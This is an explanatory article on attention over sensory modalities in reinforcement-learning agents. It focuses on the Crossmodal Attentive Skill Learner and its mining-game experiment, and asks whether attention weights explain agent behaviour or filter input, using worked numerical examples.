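# Attention over sensory modalities in reinforcement-learning agents, as explanation and as filter

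## Agents with several senses, and what it means to use one

Attention over sensory modalities is a technique for artificial agents that take in several kinds of input at once, such as video and sound. At each moment, a small part of the agent's neural network computes a weight for each kind of input and scales the input by that weight before passing it on. The agent learns these weights together with its behaviour. Researchers have interpreted them both as a record of which sense the agent relies on and as a filter that keeps out useless input.

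*Crossmodal Attentive Skill Learner* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent trained on video and sound whose attention can be read both as an explanation and as a filter. In a simulated mining game, the attention weight on sound rose before a sound the agent needed and dropped to zero immediately after it, but the agent's memory took in sound only at the moment of that signal. When the agent appears to be using its hearing therefore depends on whether one measures the attention weight or what enters memory.

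### Acting on part of the picture

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly observes its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. Its *return* is the total of all rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Many robot policies are instead trained by imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations without using rewards. This training favours any input that predicts the demonstrator's next action, whether or not the task depends on that input.

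Most agents observe only some of what matters, a condition known as *partial observability*. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a version of the game Battleship in which the agent learns after each shot only whether that shot hit. The agent can see neither the ships nor its earlier shots, so unless it remembers where it has fired, it may well fire at the same square twice.

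Extra senses narrow the gap. In *PolyUMI*, Lynch, Colgate and Chalvatzaki (2026) present a hand-held gripper that records camera images, touch, contact sound and proprioception (a robot's sense of its own joints) for training robots by imitation. In their experiments, touch and sound revealed things about a task that vision missed. But sound is awkward to add because it is brief. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that a click or a beep is over at once, whereas an object stays in view for many frames. Their robot policy, HEAR, also learned from recorded episodes rather than from reward. Like many large robot policies, it computes a short run of movements and carries them out before taking in anything new. A microwave's "ding" could start and end during one such run, so HEAR keeps a separate running memory of what the microphone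 picks up.

The usual form of memory in a reinforcement-learning agent is a recurrent network. At each time step, the network computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous list and the current observation. This change is called the *memory update*. Because the list has a fixed length, it can hold only a running summary of the past. In one widespread design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates control the update. A *gate* is a learned value between 0 and 1. One gate sets how much of the old memory the network keeps, and another sets how much new input it adds.

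Such a network can remember a single observation for a long time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker put an agent in a T-shaped maze where a sign at the start showed whether the goal lay north or south. The agent then had to go down a corridor in which every position looked alike before it reached the junction. The LSTM agent learned the task in all ten training runs at every corridor length Bakker tried up to 50 steps. Agents with the two other kinds of memory in the comparison succeeded only in much shorter corridors.

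Each of an agent's sensory channels, such as video, audio, touch or proprioception, is called a *modality*. The network extracts numbers called features from each modality's raw input, and an *attention weight* is a learned number that scales one modality's features at one time step. The weights over all modalities sum to one, so in an agent with only sound and video, a weight of 0.8 on sound leaves 0.2 for video. These weights describe what flows into the network at a given step. Treating them as a measure of what the agent is using is problematic, first because it is unclear what "using" a modality means.

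### Three things that "use" can mean

Someone who asks whether an agent is using its microphone right now may want to know whether a different sound would have changed what the agent does at this step, or what it stores. Or they may only want to know whether the agent would have succeeded by the end of the episode without the sound.

Removing a sensory input can affect an agent's current action, its memory and its later reward differently, as an invented example shows. A wheeled robot with a camera and a microphone starts in a plain corridor and hears one tone, either high or low. Ten steps later it reaches a fork, where the reward is on the left after a high tone and on the right after a low one. The robot gets 1 for the correct branch and 0 for the other, and it has learned to choose correctly every time. If silence replaces the tone, the robot's action at that step does not change, because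 it would drive forward after either tone. Its memory does change, because it no longer holds a high or a low tone. At the fork it can then only guess, so its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

Small changes to this example give different results. If a lamp at the fork also shows the correct direction, and the robot has learned to use either cue, losing the tone still changes what it stores but doesn't hurt its final performance. A robot with no memory can still succeed if it steers towards the left wall on a high tone and the right wall on a low one, then keeps to whichever wall is close.

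| Effect of replacing the tone with silence | Action at that step | Memory after that step | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain corridor | unchanged | changed | falls from 1 to 0.5 |
| Lamp at the fork | unchanged | changed | stays at 1 |
| Robot without memory, steering by the walls | changed | none to change | falls from 1 to 0.5 |

The robot that steers by the walls is a plausible case. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) compares an agent that has internal memory with one that has none, in a task where both can store a cue in their surroundings. Recordings of their behavior do not show whether an agent relies on its internal memory. The paper tests this by letting the agent see the cue and then, mid-run, intervening on the part of the environment that might be storing it. An agent that still returned to its original wall and collected the reward must have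 stored the cue internally.

The plain corridor also has real counterparts. Bakker's maze uses a sign in place of the tone. In *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation* (2020), an agent has to find an object in a building by its sound, which lasts only for a limited time, so the agent must keep searching after the sound stops.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, draw part of the same distinction. They separate an agent's behaviour, meaning the action it takes in a given situation, from its outcomes, chiefly the return it can expect. In their example, a self-driving car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, but turning left would have led to the destination by a route of equal length. The sign therefore influences the turn but not the distance travelled. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning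 with Shapley Values* (2023), they had already shown that dividing credit for a policy's choices among its inputs explains the agent's decisions but not its performance. They do not set out to explain memory, which links behaviour to outcomes in an agent that hears something once and needs it later.

The effect on memory is probably the easiest of the three to find and the least informative. Almost any input changes the state of a recurrent network, whether or not the network has been trained. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting values and trained only the parts around it. The agents could still recall input over hundreds of steps. A trace of a sound in an agent's memory therefore doesn't prove that training taught the agent to store it.

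An agent also does not necessarily act on the information it stores. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained probes, simple readouts that predict some fact about the game from the hidden state, on an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and then used them to edit that state. Most of the edits had little effect on the agent's actions, and only the probe for the directions in which boxes would move had a strong effect. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found a similar division in a navigating agent. Starting the agent with a ready-made memory of the solution reduced its typical convergence time to 50 steps. Randomising the part of that memory identified by a correlation analysis raised the time back to about 250 steps, while the rest of the state was irrelevant to the task.

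### Faithfulness and contribution

An explanation of an agent's behaviour is *faithful* if it matches what actually caused that behaviour. Much of the term's present meaning comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, as when a judge trusts a false account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend. They also object to the idea that some models are interpretable by design, and use attention as their example. Attention weights are part of the model's computation, but the claim that they reveal its reasons still needs testing.

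Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass such a test everywhere, so they asked for degrees of faithfulness, where a method could be faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only judge it through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and may disagree. In an agent, a plot of attention weights might match what drives the memory update and be quite wrong about what drives the action, so anyone who calls the plot faithful, or says the agent uses a sense, needs to specify which effect they mean.

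The most direct way to test whether a modality affects an output is to remove the modality or replace it with something uninformative. The modality's *contribution* is how much the output then changes. The output may be a gate, an action or success at the task, and a modality's contribution to one is weak evidence of its contribution to the others. Omidshafiei and colleagues measured contributions to the LSTM's gates by leaving one input at a time out of the calculation. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured contributions to task success in a robot policy trained by imitation. They replaced an input for part of an episode and let the robot continue acting, which is called a closed-loop test.

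An input's contribution also depends on what the agent does without it, which its ordinary behaviour may not reveal. Beechey and colleagues imagine two versions of their car at a junction whose sign gives a direction and a distance. Car A follows the direction, and picks at random if it cannot read it. Car B turns right if it reads either "right" or "10 miles", and picks at random only if it can read neither. When the whole sign is visible, both cars always turn right. If the direction is covered, car A picks at random, while car B still turns right because it can read the distance.

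### When two senses say the same thing

Car B shows why testing an agent's senses one at a time can be misleading. Covering only the direction or only the distance does not change the car's turn, so someone who tested them separately would report that neither contributes to it. But with both covered, the car turns right only half the time.

*Redundant modalities* carry the same task information, so either can replace the other, as with the tone and the lamp in the corridor. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) distinguishes redundancy from information about the target that only one modality holds, and from synergy, which is information that emerges only from the two together. Removing one modality at a time wrongly makes each look useless under pure redundancy, because the other can replace it, and solely responsible under pure synergy, because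 losing either one ruins performance.

One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among partners. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result. In the corridor with the lamp, the robot is correct half the time with neither cue. Adding the tone first raises success from 0.5 to 1, but adding it after the lamp changes nothing, so the tone's average contribution is 0.25. The lamp also gets 0.25, and together they account for the whole gain of 0.5. Beechey and colleagues get the same two figures for car B. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the general point about language models. If two parts play an identical and critical role and either one is enough, removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value credits them equally.

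Real senses are seldom perfect copies of each other, so removing them one at a time underestimates their joint value by less. In a forecasting experiment in *TempShap* (2026), two inputs were equally noisy versions of one signal, and one-at-a-time removal credited the pair with about half of its joint value, rather than none. Even when two senses carry the same information, the agent may have learned to use only one. If the lamp and the tone carry the same message but a robot has learned to respond only to the tone, it will miss the message when the tone is removed, even if the lamp is still there.

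### Two claims about the weights

Omidshafiei and colleagues claim in one sentence of their abstract that attention anticipates and identifies useful features and that it filters out irrelevant senses. The first claim suggests that the weights can be read as an explanation, so that a high weight on sound means the agent is relying on sound. This holds only if the weights match what causes the agent's behavior, which researchers can check by interfering with the senses and comparing the results. The second claim is about *filtering*, which means reducing the effect of input that does not help the task. Because this is a claim about performance, researchers can test it by comparing agents with and without attention when some of the input is useless, even if nobody can read the weights. Omidshafiei and colleagues offer learning curves as evidence for the benefit of filtering, and traces of attention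 and gates as evidence of what goes on inside the agent.

Attention weights can explain an agent's behaviour while failing as a filter, or the reverse. Suppose the robot in the plain corridor has a faulty microphone that hisses all the way to the fork. If the weight on sound jumps with every burst of hiss and the robot swerves each time, the weights are an accurate guide to its behaviour, but the filter has failed. If the weight on sound instead drops to zero once the tone is over, the filter works, because it keeps out the hiss. But at the fork all the weight is then on video, so anyone who takes the weights for an explanation will conclude that the robot turned left because of something it saw, when it turned because of a tone it heard ten steps earlier.

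## How an attention layer weighs the senses

The Crossmodal Attentive Skill Learner (CASL), an agent built by Omidshafiei and colleagues, has an attention layer between its sensors and its LSTM. The layer computes the attention weights from the current features of every sensor and the LSTM's previous hidden state. The agent's actions and its estimates of future reward depend only on the LSTM's output, so input from the camera or microphone can affect them only through the attention layer.

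### From features to weights

CASL's raw inputs are a greyscale image and a spectrogram, which is a picture of a sound with time along one side and pitch along the other. Three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across a picture, turn each input into a list of features. Write x_m for the list from sensor m, and h(t−1) for the hidden state one step ago. The attention layer first mixes all of these into one hidden vector, z:

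z = tanh( Σ (W_m x_m + b_m) + W_h h(t−1) + b_h )

The sum runs over the sensors. Each W is a matrix of learned numbers and each b is a learned offset. The matrices bring lists of different lengths to a common length, so that the layer can add them, and the function tanh squeezes every entry of the result into the range from −1 to 1. Another matrix then turns z into one score per modality, and the softmax function turns the scores into the attention weights, α:

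α = softmax( W_z z + b_z )

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The weights are therefore positive and sum to one.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. An agent has one sound feature, one video feature and one number in memory, which is 0.8 while the agent is waiting for a tone and −0.8 once it has heard it. Suppose that after training the two entries of z are tanh(sound + memory) and tanh(video), and that each score is twice the matching entry. With a faint sound of 0.2, a video feature of 0.5 and a memory of 0.8, the entries are tanh(1.0) = 0.76 and tanh(0.5) = 0.46, so the scores are 1.52 for sound and 0.92 for video. Since e^1.52 is about 4.59 and e^0.92 is about 2.52, the weight on sound is 4.59 / (4.59 + 2.52), or 0.65, and the weight on video is 0.35.

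| Sound | Video | Memory | Score for sound | Score for video | Weight on sound | Weight on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.07 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The top two rows have the same sound and picture and differ only in the memory, yet the weight on sound falls from 0.65 to 0.12. In the bottom row, a much louder sound reverses most of that drop.

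The weight on sound can get close to zero but never reach it. In this agent the scores lie between −2 and 2, so the weight on sound cannot drop below about 0.018. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe attention to sound as going to 0, but the actual weight must have been very small rather than zero. Other functions do produce exact zeros. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, derives one called sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from the scores and replaces any negative result with zero. In the middle row of the table, sparsemax would put all the weight on video.

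CASL can combine the weighted features by summation or concatenation. Summation adds the lists entry by entry, so they must be the same length. In the top row it gives 0.13 + 0.18 = 0.31, and the LSTM applies the same learned numbers to that total regardless of how much came from each sense. Concatenation places the lists end to end, here as (0.13, 0.18), so the LSTM has separate learned numbers for sound and video. It can use them to multiply a small entry back up, which is one reason an attention weight alone doesn't measure a sense's contribution. Omidshafiei and colleagues assumed concatenation when they calculated how much each sense contributed to the LSTM's gates. Under either method, each sense has a single weight, so the layer turns the whole sense up or down and cannot favour a beep over a hiss in the same spectrogram.

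### Exogenous and endogenous attention

The formula for z adds terms from the sensors to a term from memory. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the sensor terms exogenous attention and the memory term endogenous attention. They took this distinction from vision research, citing Carrasco's 2011 review, *Visual attention*. The review traces it to William James, who in 1890 separated passive, reflexive attention from active, voluntary attention.

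Psychologists usually distinguish endogenous from exogenous attention with a test that Michael Posner published in 1980. A person looks at the centre of a screen and responds to a target that appears to one side. A sign at the centre showing where the target will probably appear prompts endogenous attention, while a brief flash beside one of the possible places draws exogenous attention. Endogenous attention takes about 300 milliseconds to deploy, according to Carrasco, and people can sustain it for as long as the task needs. Exogenous attention peaks after 100 to 120 milliseconds and fades quickly. People can adjust to how reliable the central sign is, but they find the flash extremely hard to ignore, even when they know it carries no information.

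Lee and Carrasco (2026) still use these definitions in *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation*, where they asked people to judge which way a striped patch was tilted. Both kinds of attention improved judgements at the attended place and worsened them at the unattended one. Softmax creates a similar trade-off in CASL, because increasing the weight on sound reduces the weight on video by the same amount.

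The analogy is loose in other respects. The experiments concern places in the visual field, whereas CASL divides its attention between senses. Neither term is voluntary in any obvious way, as the network computes both in the same pass at every step. The difference in speed carries over only weakly, in that a sound can affect the weights through the exogenous terms at the step when it arrives, but through memory only from the next step on.

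The exogenous terms pool input from all the sensors, so the sight of an object can raise the weight on sound before there is anything to hear. If a person started listening because they expected a sound, a psychologist would call that endogenous attention. In CASL, the exogenous terms alone could produce the same behaviour, provided that the current picture is enough to prompt it. Anticipatory attention therefore does not prove that the agent's memory is steering its attention.

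The effects of the two parts also can't be cleanly separated, because the parts go through tanh together. In the invented agent, switching the memory from 0.8 to −0.8 lowers the weight on sound by 0.53 when the sound is faint, but by only 0.27 when the sound feature is 1.2. Anyone reporting how much of the attention was endogenous therefore has to state what the agent was seeing and hearing at the time.

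Some psychologists now think two categories of attention, exogenous and endogenous, are too few even for people. *Selection history* (Failing and Theeuwes, 2017) reviews evidence that attention is often drawn to things that brought a reward in the past, even if they neither stand out nor matter for the current task. CASL has no separate term for this effect. Past rewards shape both its exogenous and endogenous terms through the learned matrices.

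### Learning the weights from reward

In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Omidshafiei and colleagues stress that agents learn when to attend to each sense "without reliance on supervisory data"; no one labels the moments when the agent should listen. This is possible because every operation in the layer is smooth. A small change to any entry of W_m, W_h or W_z slightly changes the attention weights, which changes what enters the LSTM and therefore the probability of each action. Backpropagation calculates all these effects in one backward pass through the network.

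When an action leads to more reward than the agent had estimated, training makes that action more probable in similar circumstances, and when it leads to less, less probable. Training adjusts the earlier layers as well as the last one. In the plain corridor, for example, the robot's choice at the fork depends on its memory of the tone. That memory depends on what the LSTM took in when the tone sounded, which depended on the weight on sound at that moment. If training traces the effects back far enough in time, a reward at the fork can raise the weight that the robot gives to sound ten steps earlier.

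A CASL agent learns several sub-policies, called options, and follows each one until a learned condition ends it. It uses the LSTM's output to estimate the value of each option, choose actions within it and set the probability of ending it. Learning signals from all three pass back through the same attention weights, so a high weight on sound might mean that sound is useful for any of them.

How far each score moves follows from a short formula that Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive for transformers. Let L be the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and let b_m be the rate at which L rises as the weight on modality m grows. A negative b_m means that more weight on that modality would help. The gradient of the loss with respect to the modality's score s_m is then

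∂L/∂s_m = α_m (b_m − b̄)

where b̄ is the average of all the b values, weighted by the current attention weights. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. A score therefore rises when its modality helps more than the weighted average does, and falls when it helps less. Agarwal and colleagues derived this for networks that learn from correct answers, but the step from weights to scores uses only the softmax function. It should hold equally for a network trained by reward, with different values of b. Litman makes the link to reinforcement learning explicit by proving that this gradient is identical to an advantage-based policy gradient, a standard rule for training agents. The layer learns as if each modality were an action and its helpfulness the reward for choosing it.

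Suppose that extra weight would help on sound (b = −1) and make no difference on video (b = 0). With 0.65 of the weight on sound, the weighted average of b is −0.65 and the gradient for sound is 0.65 × (−1 + 0.65), or about −0.23. Training therefore raises the score for sound and lowers the score for video by the same amount. An agent whose weight on sound shrinks early in training gets very little signal to raise it again. If the weight had already shrunk to 0.02, the gradient would be only about −0.02, even though sound is just as useful as before.

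Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that makes this worse. Content with a high attention weight also gets larger updates, so it becomes more useful and receives even more weight. Similarly, in CASL, the filters for a neglected sense learn slowly, although some signal still reaches them through the computation of the attention weights.

### The entropy bonus

One way to counter early neglect is to reward the agent for spreading its attention. The entropy of the weights, −Σ α_m log α_m, measures how even they are. With two modalities, it is zero when one has all the weight and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when each has half. The top row of the table above has an entropy of 0.65, and the middle row 0.37. An entropy bonus multiplies this number by a chosen strength and adds the result to the quantity that training maximises. Omidshafiei and colleagues report that such a bonus encouraged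 the agent to explore different ways of attending during training, but they give it only one sentence and don't state its strength.

The entropy bonus rewards spreading weight across the senses whether or not this helps with the task, so a weight can partly reflect the bonus rather than the usefulness of the sense. Litman proves that the weights which maximise an average score plus τ times their entropy are exactly the softmax of the scores divided by τ. If the benefit of a sense grew in proportion to its weight, and moving all the weight from sound to video gained the agent 0.1, the best weight on sound would still be 0.12 with a bonus of strength τ = 0.05. With τ = 0.01, it would be less than 0.0001.

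If the weights do not affect the agent's success at the task, even a weak bonus makes an equal split the best one. A weight of 0.5 on sound could therefore mean either that the agent relies on both senses or that its success does not depend on the weights. Such a bonus might also explain why an agent keeps some weight on a sound it does not yet need, but it would not by itself explain why that weight rises at a particular moment. In the mining game, CASL's attention to sound fell to about zero despite the bonus, so the learned preference for video must have been much stronger than the bonus's effect at that point.

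### Attention in a transformer

Many recent robot policies use a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, instead of a layer like CASL's. A transformer works on tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. A camera image may supply one token or several hundred, and a touch sensor perhaps one. From every token the network computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, applies softmax to get weights, and uses the weights to mix the values. For all tokens at once, this is

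softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. A query and a key match well when their dot product is large, that is, when multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives a large number.

The division by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Litman gives the usual justification. If the entries are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of d. For keys of length 64, a typical score would be about 8 away from zero. A gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight almost 3,000 times the other. Dividing by √64 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

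A transformer has a table of attention weights where CASL has a single list, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. It normally computes several such tables in parallel units called heads, then repeats the process in further layers. In *Modality Selection and Skill Segmentation via Cross-Modality Attention*, Jiang, Ota and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer policy by imitation to assemble furniture in simulation. Its inputs were two cameras, touch and proprioception, each at two consecutive time steps, which makes eight tokens. With two layers of eight heads, the policy computes 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 attention weights every time it plans a movement.

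To plot attention over the course of a task, Jiang and colleagues used only the last layer and averaged its heads. They chose the last layer because it is most directly connected to the final decision. The averaging leaves a table of 64 numbers, and the researchers do not describe how they reduced it to a single number for each modality.

### How the summary can change the ranking

These choices can determine which sense appears to matter most. Suppose a policy has four camera tokens and one sound token. In the row for the token from which the policy computes its action, head A puts 0.60 on sound and 0.10 on each camera token, while head B puts 0.10 on sound and 0.225 on each camera token.

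| Heads | Tokens of one modality | Camera | Sound | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | summed | 0.40 | 0.60 | sound |
| B only | summed | 0.90 | 0.10 | camera |
| average of A and B | summed | 0.65 | 0.35 | camera |
| average of A and B | averaged | 0.16 | 0.35 | sound |

The bottom two rows use the same weights. The sum measures how much of the mixture comes from the camera, and the average measures how much weight a typical camera token gets. Summing favours senses with many tokens. If an image supplied 196 tokens and the microphone one, even attention would give the camera 99.5% of the total. It might be fairer to compare each sense's sum with its share under even attention. In the example, the camera's 0.65 is below its even share of 0.80, while sound's 0.35 is well above its even share of 0.20.

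Jiang and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because each of their inputs has the same number of tokens. Merging the two cameras into a single modality called vision would bring it back.

The choice of layer can also reverse a ranking, since the tokens in a later layer are already mixtures of earlier ones. Suppose the last layer puts 0.6 of its attention on the sound token and 0.4 on a single camera token, so that sound ranks first. If, in the layer below, the sound token drew 80% of its content from the camera and the camera token drew only on itself, then the camera supplied 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4, or 88%, of what reaches the action. Real transformers also carry each token forward unchanged alongside the mixture, which weakens this effect. The last layer may well be closest to the decision, as Jiang and colleagues argue, but its token labels are also the least reliable guide to which sensor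 the content came from.

In some robots, no single set of attention weights covers all the senses. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 53 papers on robot learning with touch or force. In some of the designs it describes, one network plans a rough movement from images, language and joint positions, and a later stage corrects that movement using touch or force. The planning network's attention weights have no entry for touch, even if the robot could not finish the task without it.

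## The mining experiment, where attention to sound rises before it is needed

Omidshafiei and colleagues built a small mining game in which an agent must use sound to succeed. The game is a two-dimensional, Minecraft-style world with a piece of ore, a pickaxe and a shovel. The ore is either gold, which requires the pickaxe, or iron, which requires the shovel.

### Two ores that look the same

The agent sees the game as a greyscale image, in which gold and iron look identical. Each ore has its own sound, which the agent hears when it is near the ore. The agent can use vision to locate itself, the ore and the tools, but it can only tell which tool to pick from the sound. It gains 10 points for the right tool, loses 10 for the wrong one, and loses 1 for every step.

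The agent's success rate can show whether it uses sound, without any inspection of the network. Nothing in the picture reveals the type of ore, so if the two ores are equally common, an agent that picks the right tool much more than half the time must have learned the type from the sound. It must also have kept that information until it picked the tool. The success rate does not show when the sound affected the agent, or whether the attention weights reveal that timing.

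The rewards make it hard to learn to use the sound, because an agent that has only half learned to interpret it scores lower than one that guesses. Suppose, with invented step counts, that an agent which grabs the nearest tool finishes in 10 steps, while one that first goes to listen to the ore needs 16. The first agent is right half the time, so its gains and losses from the tools cancel out and it averages −10. The second averages −6 if it always picks correctly, but −12 if it is right only 70% of the time. Listening beats guessing only if the agent is right more than 80% of the time.

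Omidshafiei and colleagues found that CASL learned the game, while a network without attention failed. They attribute the failure to the hidden ore type, the need to combine sight and sound, and the scarcity of positive rewards, and conclude that agents need attention to learn some tasks.

The comparison supports this conclusion for the training method used, but probably not for LSTMs in general. An LSTM's gates can respond strongly to one sound and weakly to everything else, so a network without an attention layer could in principle store the ore's sound and ignore the rest. Bakker's LSTM learned to remember a single sign shown at the start of a corridor without an attention layer, although its inputs were much simpler than images and spectrograms. In the mining game, the attention layer seems to have helped training find a solution that a plain LSTM could also have represented. This is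 evidence that attention is useful, but we can't infer from it what a particular attention weight means at a particular step.

### Attention during an episode

Omidshafiei and colleagues plotted the attention layer's weights over an episode of the mining game to see what the layer was doing. The weight on sound gradually increased as the agent approached the ore. At the time step they label t = 6, the agent was near the ore and heard the sound that identified it. Immediately afterwards, the weight on sound fell to about zero and almost all the attention went to video.

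The sound before t = 6 was useless to the agent, so Omidshafiei and colleagues asked whether the agent needed to attend to it and whether doing so wasted some of its limited memory. They examined the LSTM's gates to investigate the memory question. Testing whether the agent needed to attend to the early sound would require a different experiment that held the weight on sound at zero until t = 6 and checked whether the agent still picked the right tool.

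They found a similar rise in attention in Amidar, an Atari 2600 game. The player moves through a maze of straight paths, painting them to score points while avoiding patrolling enemies. Background sound plays throughout, and a distinct sound plays whenever the player crosses a junction for the first time. In a plot covering 1,000 frames, the weight on sound rose when the agent was near these junctions. The junctions are important for escaping enemies. They are especially hard to see when the agent's figure covers them, so the sound could confirm something that isn't visible at that moment.

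The Amidar plot is weaker evidence than the mining plot. An agent cannot do well in the mining game without sound, but agents that receive only video can score in Amidar. A high weight on sound in Amidar therefore need not mean that sound changed how the agent played. Raising the weight also lets in more background sound, because the layer has only one weight for all sound.

It is also unclear whether the Amidar agent was expecting a sound or reacting to the look of a junction. The sound plays only at junctions the agent has not yet crossed. If the agent was expecting it, attention to sound should rise near new junctions and stay low near old ones, but if the agent was reacting to the picture, attention may rise near both. Omidshafiei and colleagues enlarge one part of the plot to illustrate the pattern, but they don't count how often attention rose near old junctions or far from any junction.

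The 2020 journal version adds a second Atari game, H.E.R.O. In its abstract, Omidshafiei and colleagues repeat the claim that attention anticipates useful features. A rise in attention before a useful sound fits the usual meaning of anticipation, but it doesn't show what causes the rise, whether the agent benefits from it, or what the agent stores.

### How the LSTM updates its memory

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from one step to the next. The cell state, C, is its long-term store. The hidden state, h, is the version of that store which the rest of the network uses, for example to compute the agent's actions. Write u(t) for the weighted features that come out of the attention layer at step t. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the new cell state are then

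f(t) = σ( W_f [u(t), h(t−1)] + b_f )

i(t) = σ( W_i [u(t), h(t−1)] + b_i )

C(t) = f(t) ⊙ C(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ tanh( W_C [u(t), h(t−1)] + b_C )

Square brackets join two lists end to end, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets each W and each bias b, as in the attention layer.

Each entry of the cell state has its own forget gate and input gate. The name "forget gate" is confusing because a value of 1 keeps the old entry and a value of 0 erases it. The input gate scales the new content, which is the tanh term in the last equation.

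For example, suppose an entry of the cell state is 0.9 and the new content is −0.8. With a forget gate of 0.95 and an input gate of 0.05, the entry becomes 0.855 − 0.04, or about 0.82, so it hardly changes. With a forget gate of 0.1 and an input gate of 0.9, it becomes 0.09 − 0.72 = −0.63, so the new content largely replaces the old.

Omidshafiei and colleagues averaged each gate's values over all entries of the cell state. At t = 6, the average forget gate value dropped and the average input gate value suddenly rose, which means the agent was overwriting much of its memory.

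This is more overwriting than recording the message requires, since a single entry of the cell state could store whether the ore is gold or iron. Perhaps the agent was also discarding what it had stored for the trip to the ore, because its next job was to choose a tool.

### Measuring what moves the gates

The gate averages show that the memory changed at t = 6, but not what changed it. Four things feed into each gate: the sound features, the video features, the previous hidden state and the bias. To find the contribution of sound to a forget gate, Omidshafiei and colleagues compute the gate a second time without the sound term and take the absolute difference:

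r_sound = | f − f_without sound |

They do the same for the other three terms, and then divide each difference by the sum of all four:

share of sound = r_sound / ( r_sound + r_video + r_memory + r_bias )

The same calculation works for the input gate. The paper calls the result a "pseudo correlation" and describes it as approximate. It compares two versions of a gate at a single moment, so it isn't a correlation in the usual sense, which would measure how two quantities vary together over time.

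An invented example shows how this works for one forget gate. Before the signal, the weight on sound is 0.4, but the gate hardly responds to background sound, so the sound term is only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The video term is 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6, the memory term is 0.8 and the bias is 0.6. These add up to 2.02, which gives a gate value of σ(2.02) = 0.883. Removing the sound term would lower the gate value to σ(2.00) = 0.881, a drop of about 0.002. Removing video instead would lower it by 0.078, memory by 0.111 and the bias by 0.078. Sound accounts for about 0.8% of the sum of these four drops.

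When the signal arrives, the weight on sound is 0.6. This gate responds strongly to the ore's sound, so the sound term is now 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6. The video term is 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4, and the other two terms stay the same. The total is −1.8, so the gate falls to 0.142 and erases most of the old entry. Without the sound term, the gate would have been 0.858.

| Input to the forget gate | Term before the signal | Share before the signal | Term at the signal | Share at the signal |
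|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.02 | 0.8% | −3.6 | 80.5% |
| Video | 0.6 | 28.9% | 0.4 | 4.7% |
| Memory | 0.8 | 41.4% | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| Bias | 0.6 | 28.9% | 0.6 | 6.6% |

The weight on sound increased by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, while sound's share of the gate increased a hundredfold. Most of the increase in share came from the gate's much stronger response to the ore's sound. If attention had stayed evenly split, sound's share would still have risen from about 1% to about 68%.

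The mining agent behaved in much the same way. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that sound contributed essentially nothing to either gate before t = 6, even though the attention weight on sound was positive. At t = 6, sound was the main cause of the drop in the forget gate and the rise in the input gate. Its contribution then returned to zero.

The result before t = 6 is the most informative, because the attention weight on sound rises as the agent walks while sound has almost no effect on the gates. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that sound was becoming more important to the agent. The zero contribution after t = 6 is less surprising. Once the weight on sound is about zero, the sound term is also about zero unless the LSTM has learned to amplify it enormously, so removing the term can't change the gate much.

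### What the gate measure leaves out

The measure covers the gates but not the content that the LSTM writes. Suppose an input gate is 0.5 and depends only on the picture, while the new content is 0.9 after one sound and −0.9 after another. A memory entry that started at zero would become 0.45 or −0.45. The memory would then record which sound had played, even though sound's share in both gates was zero.

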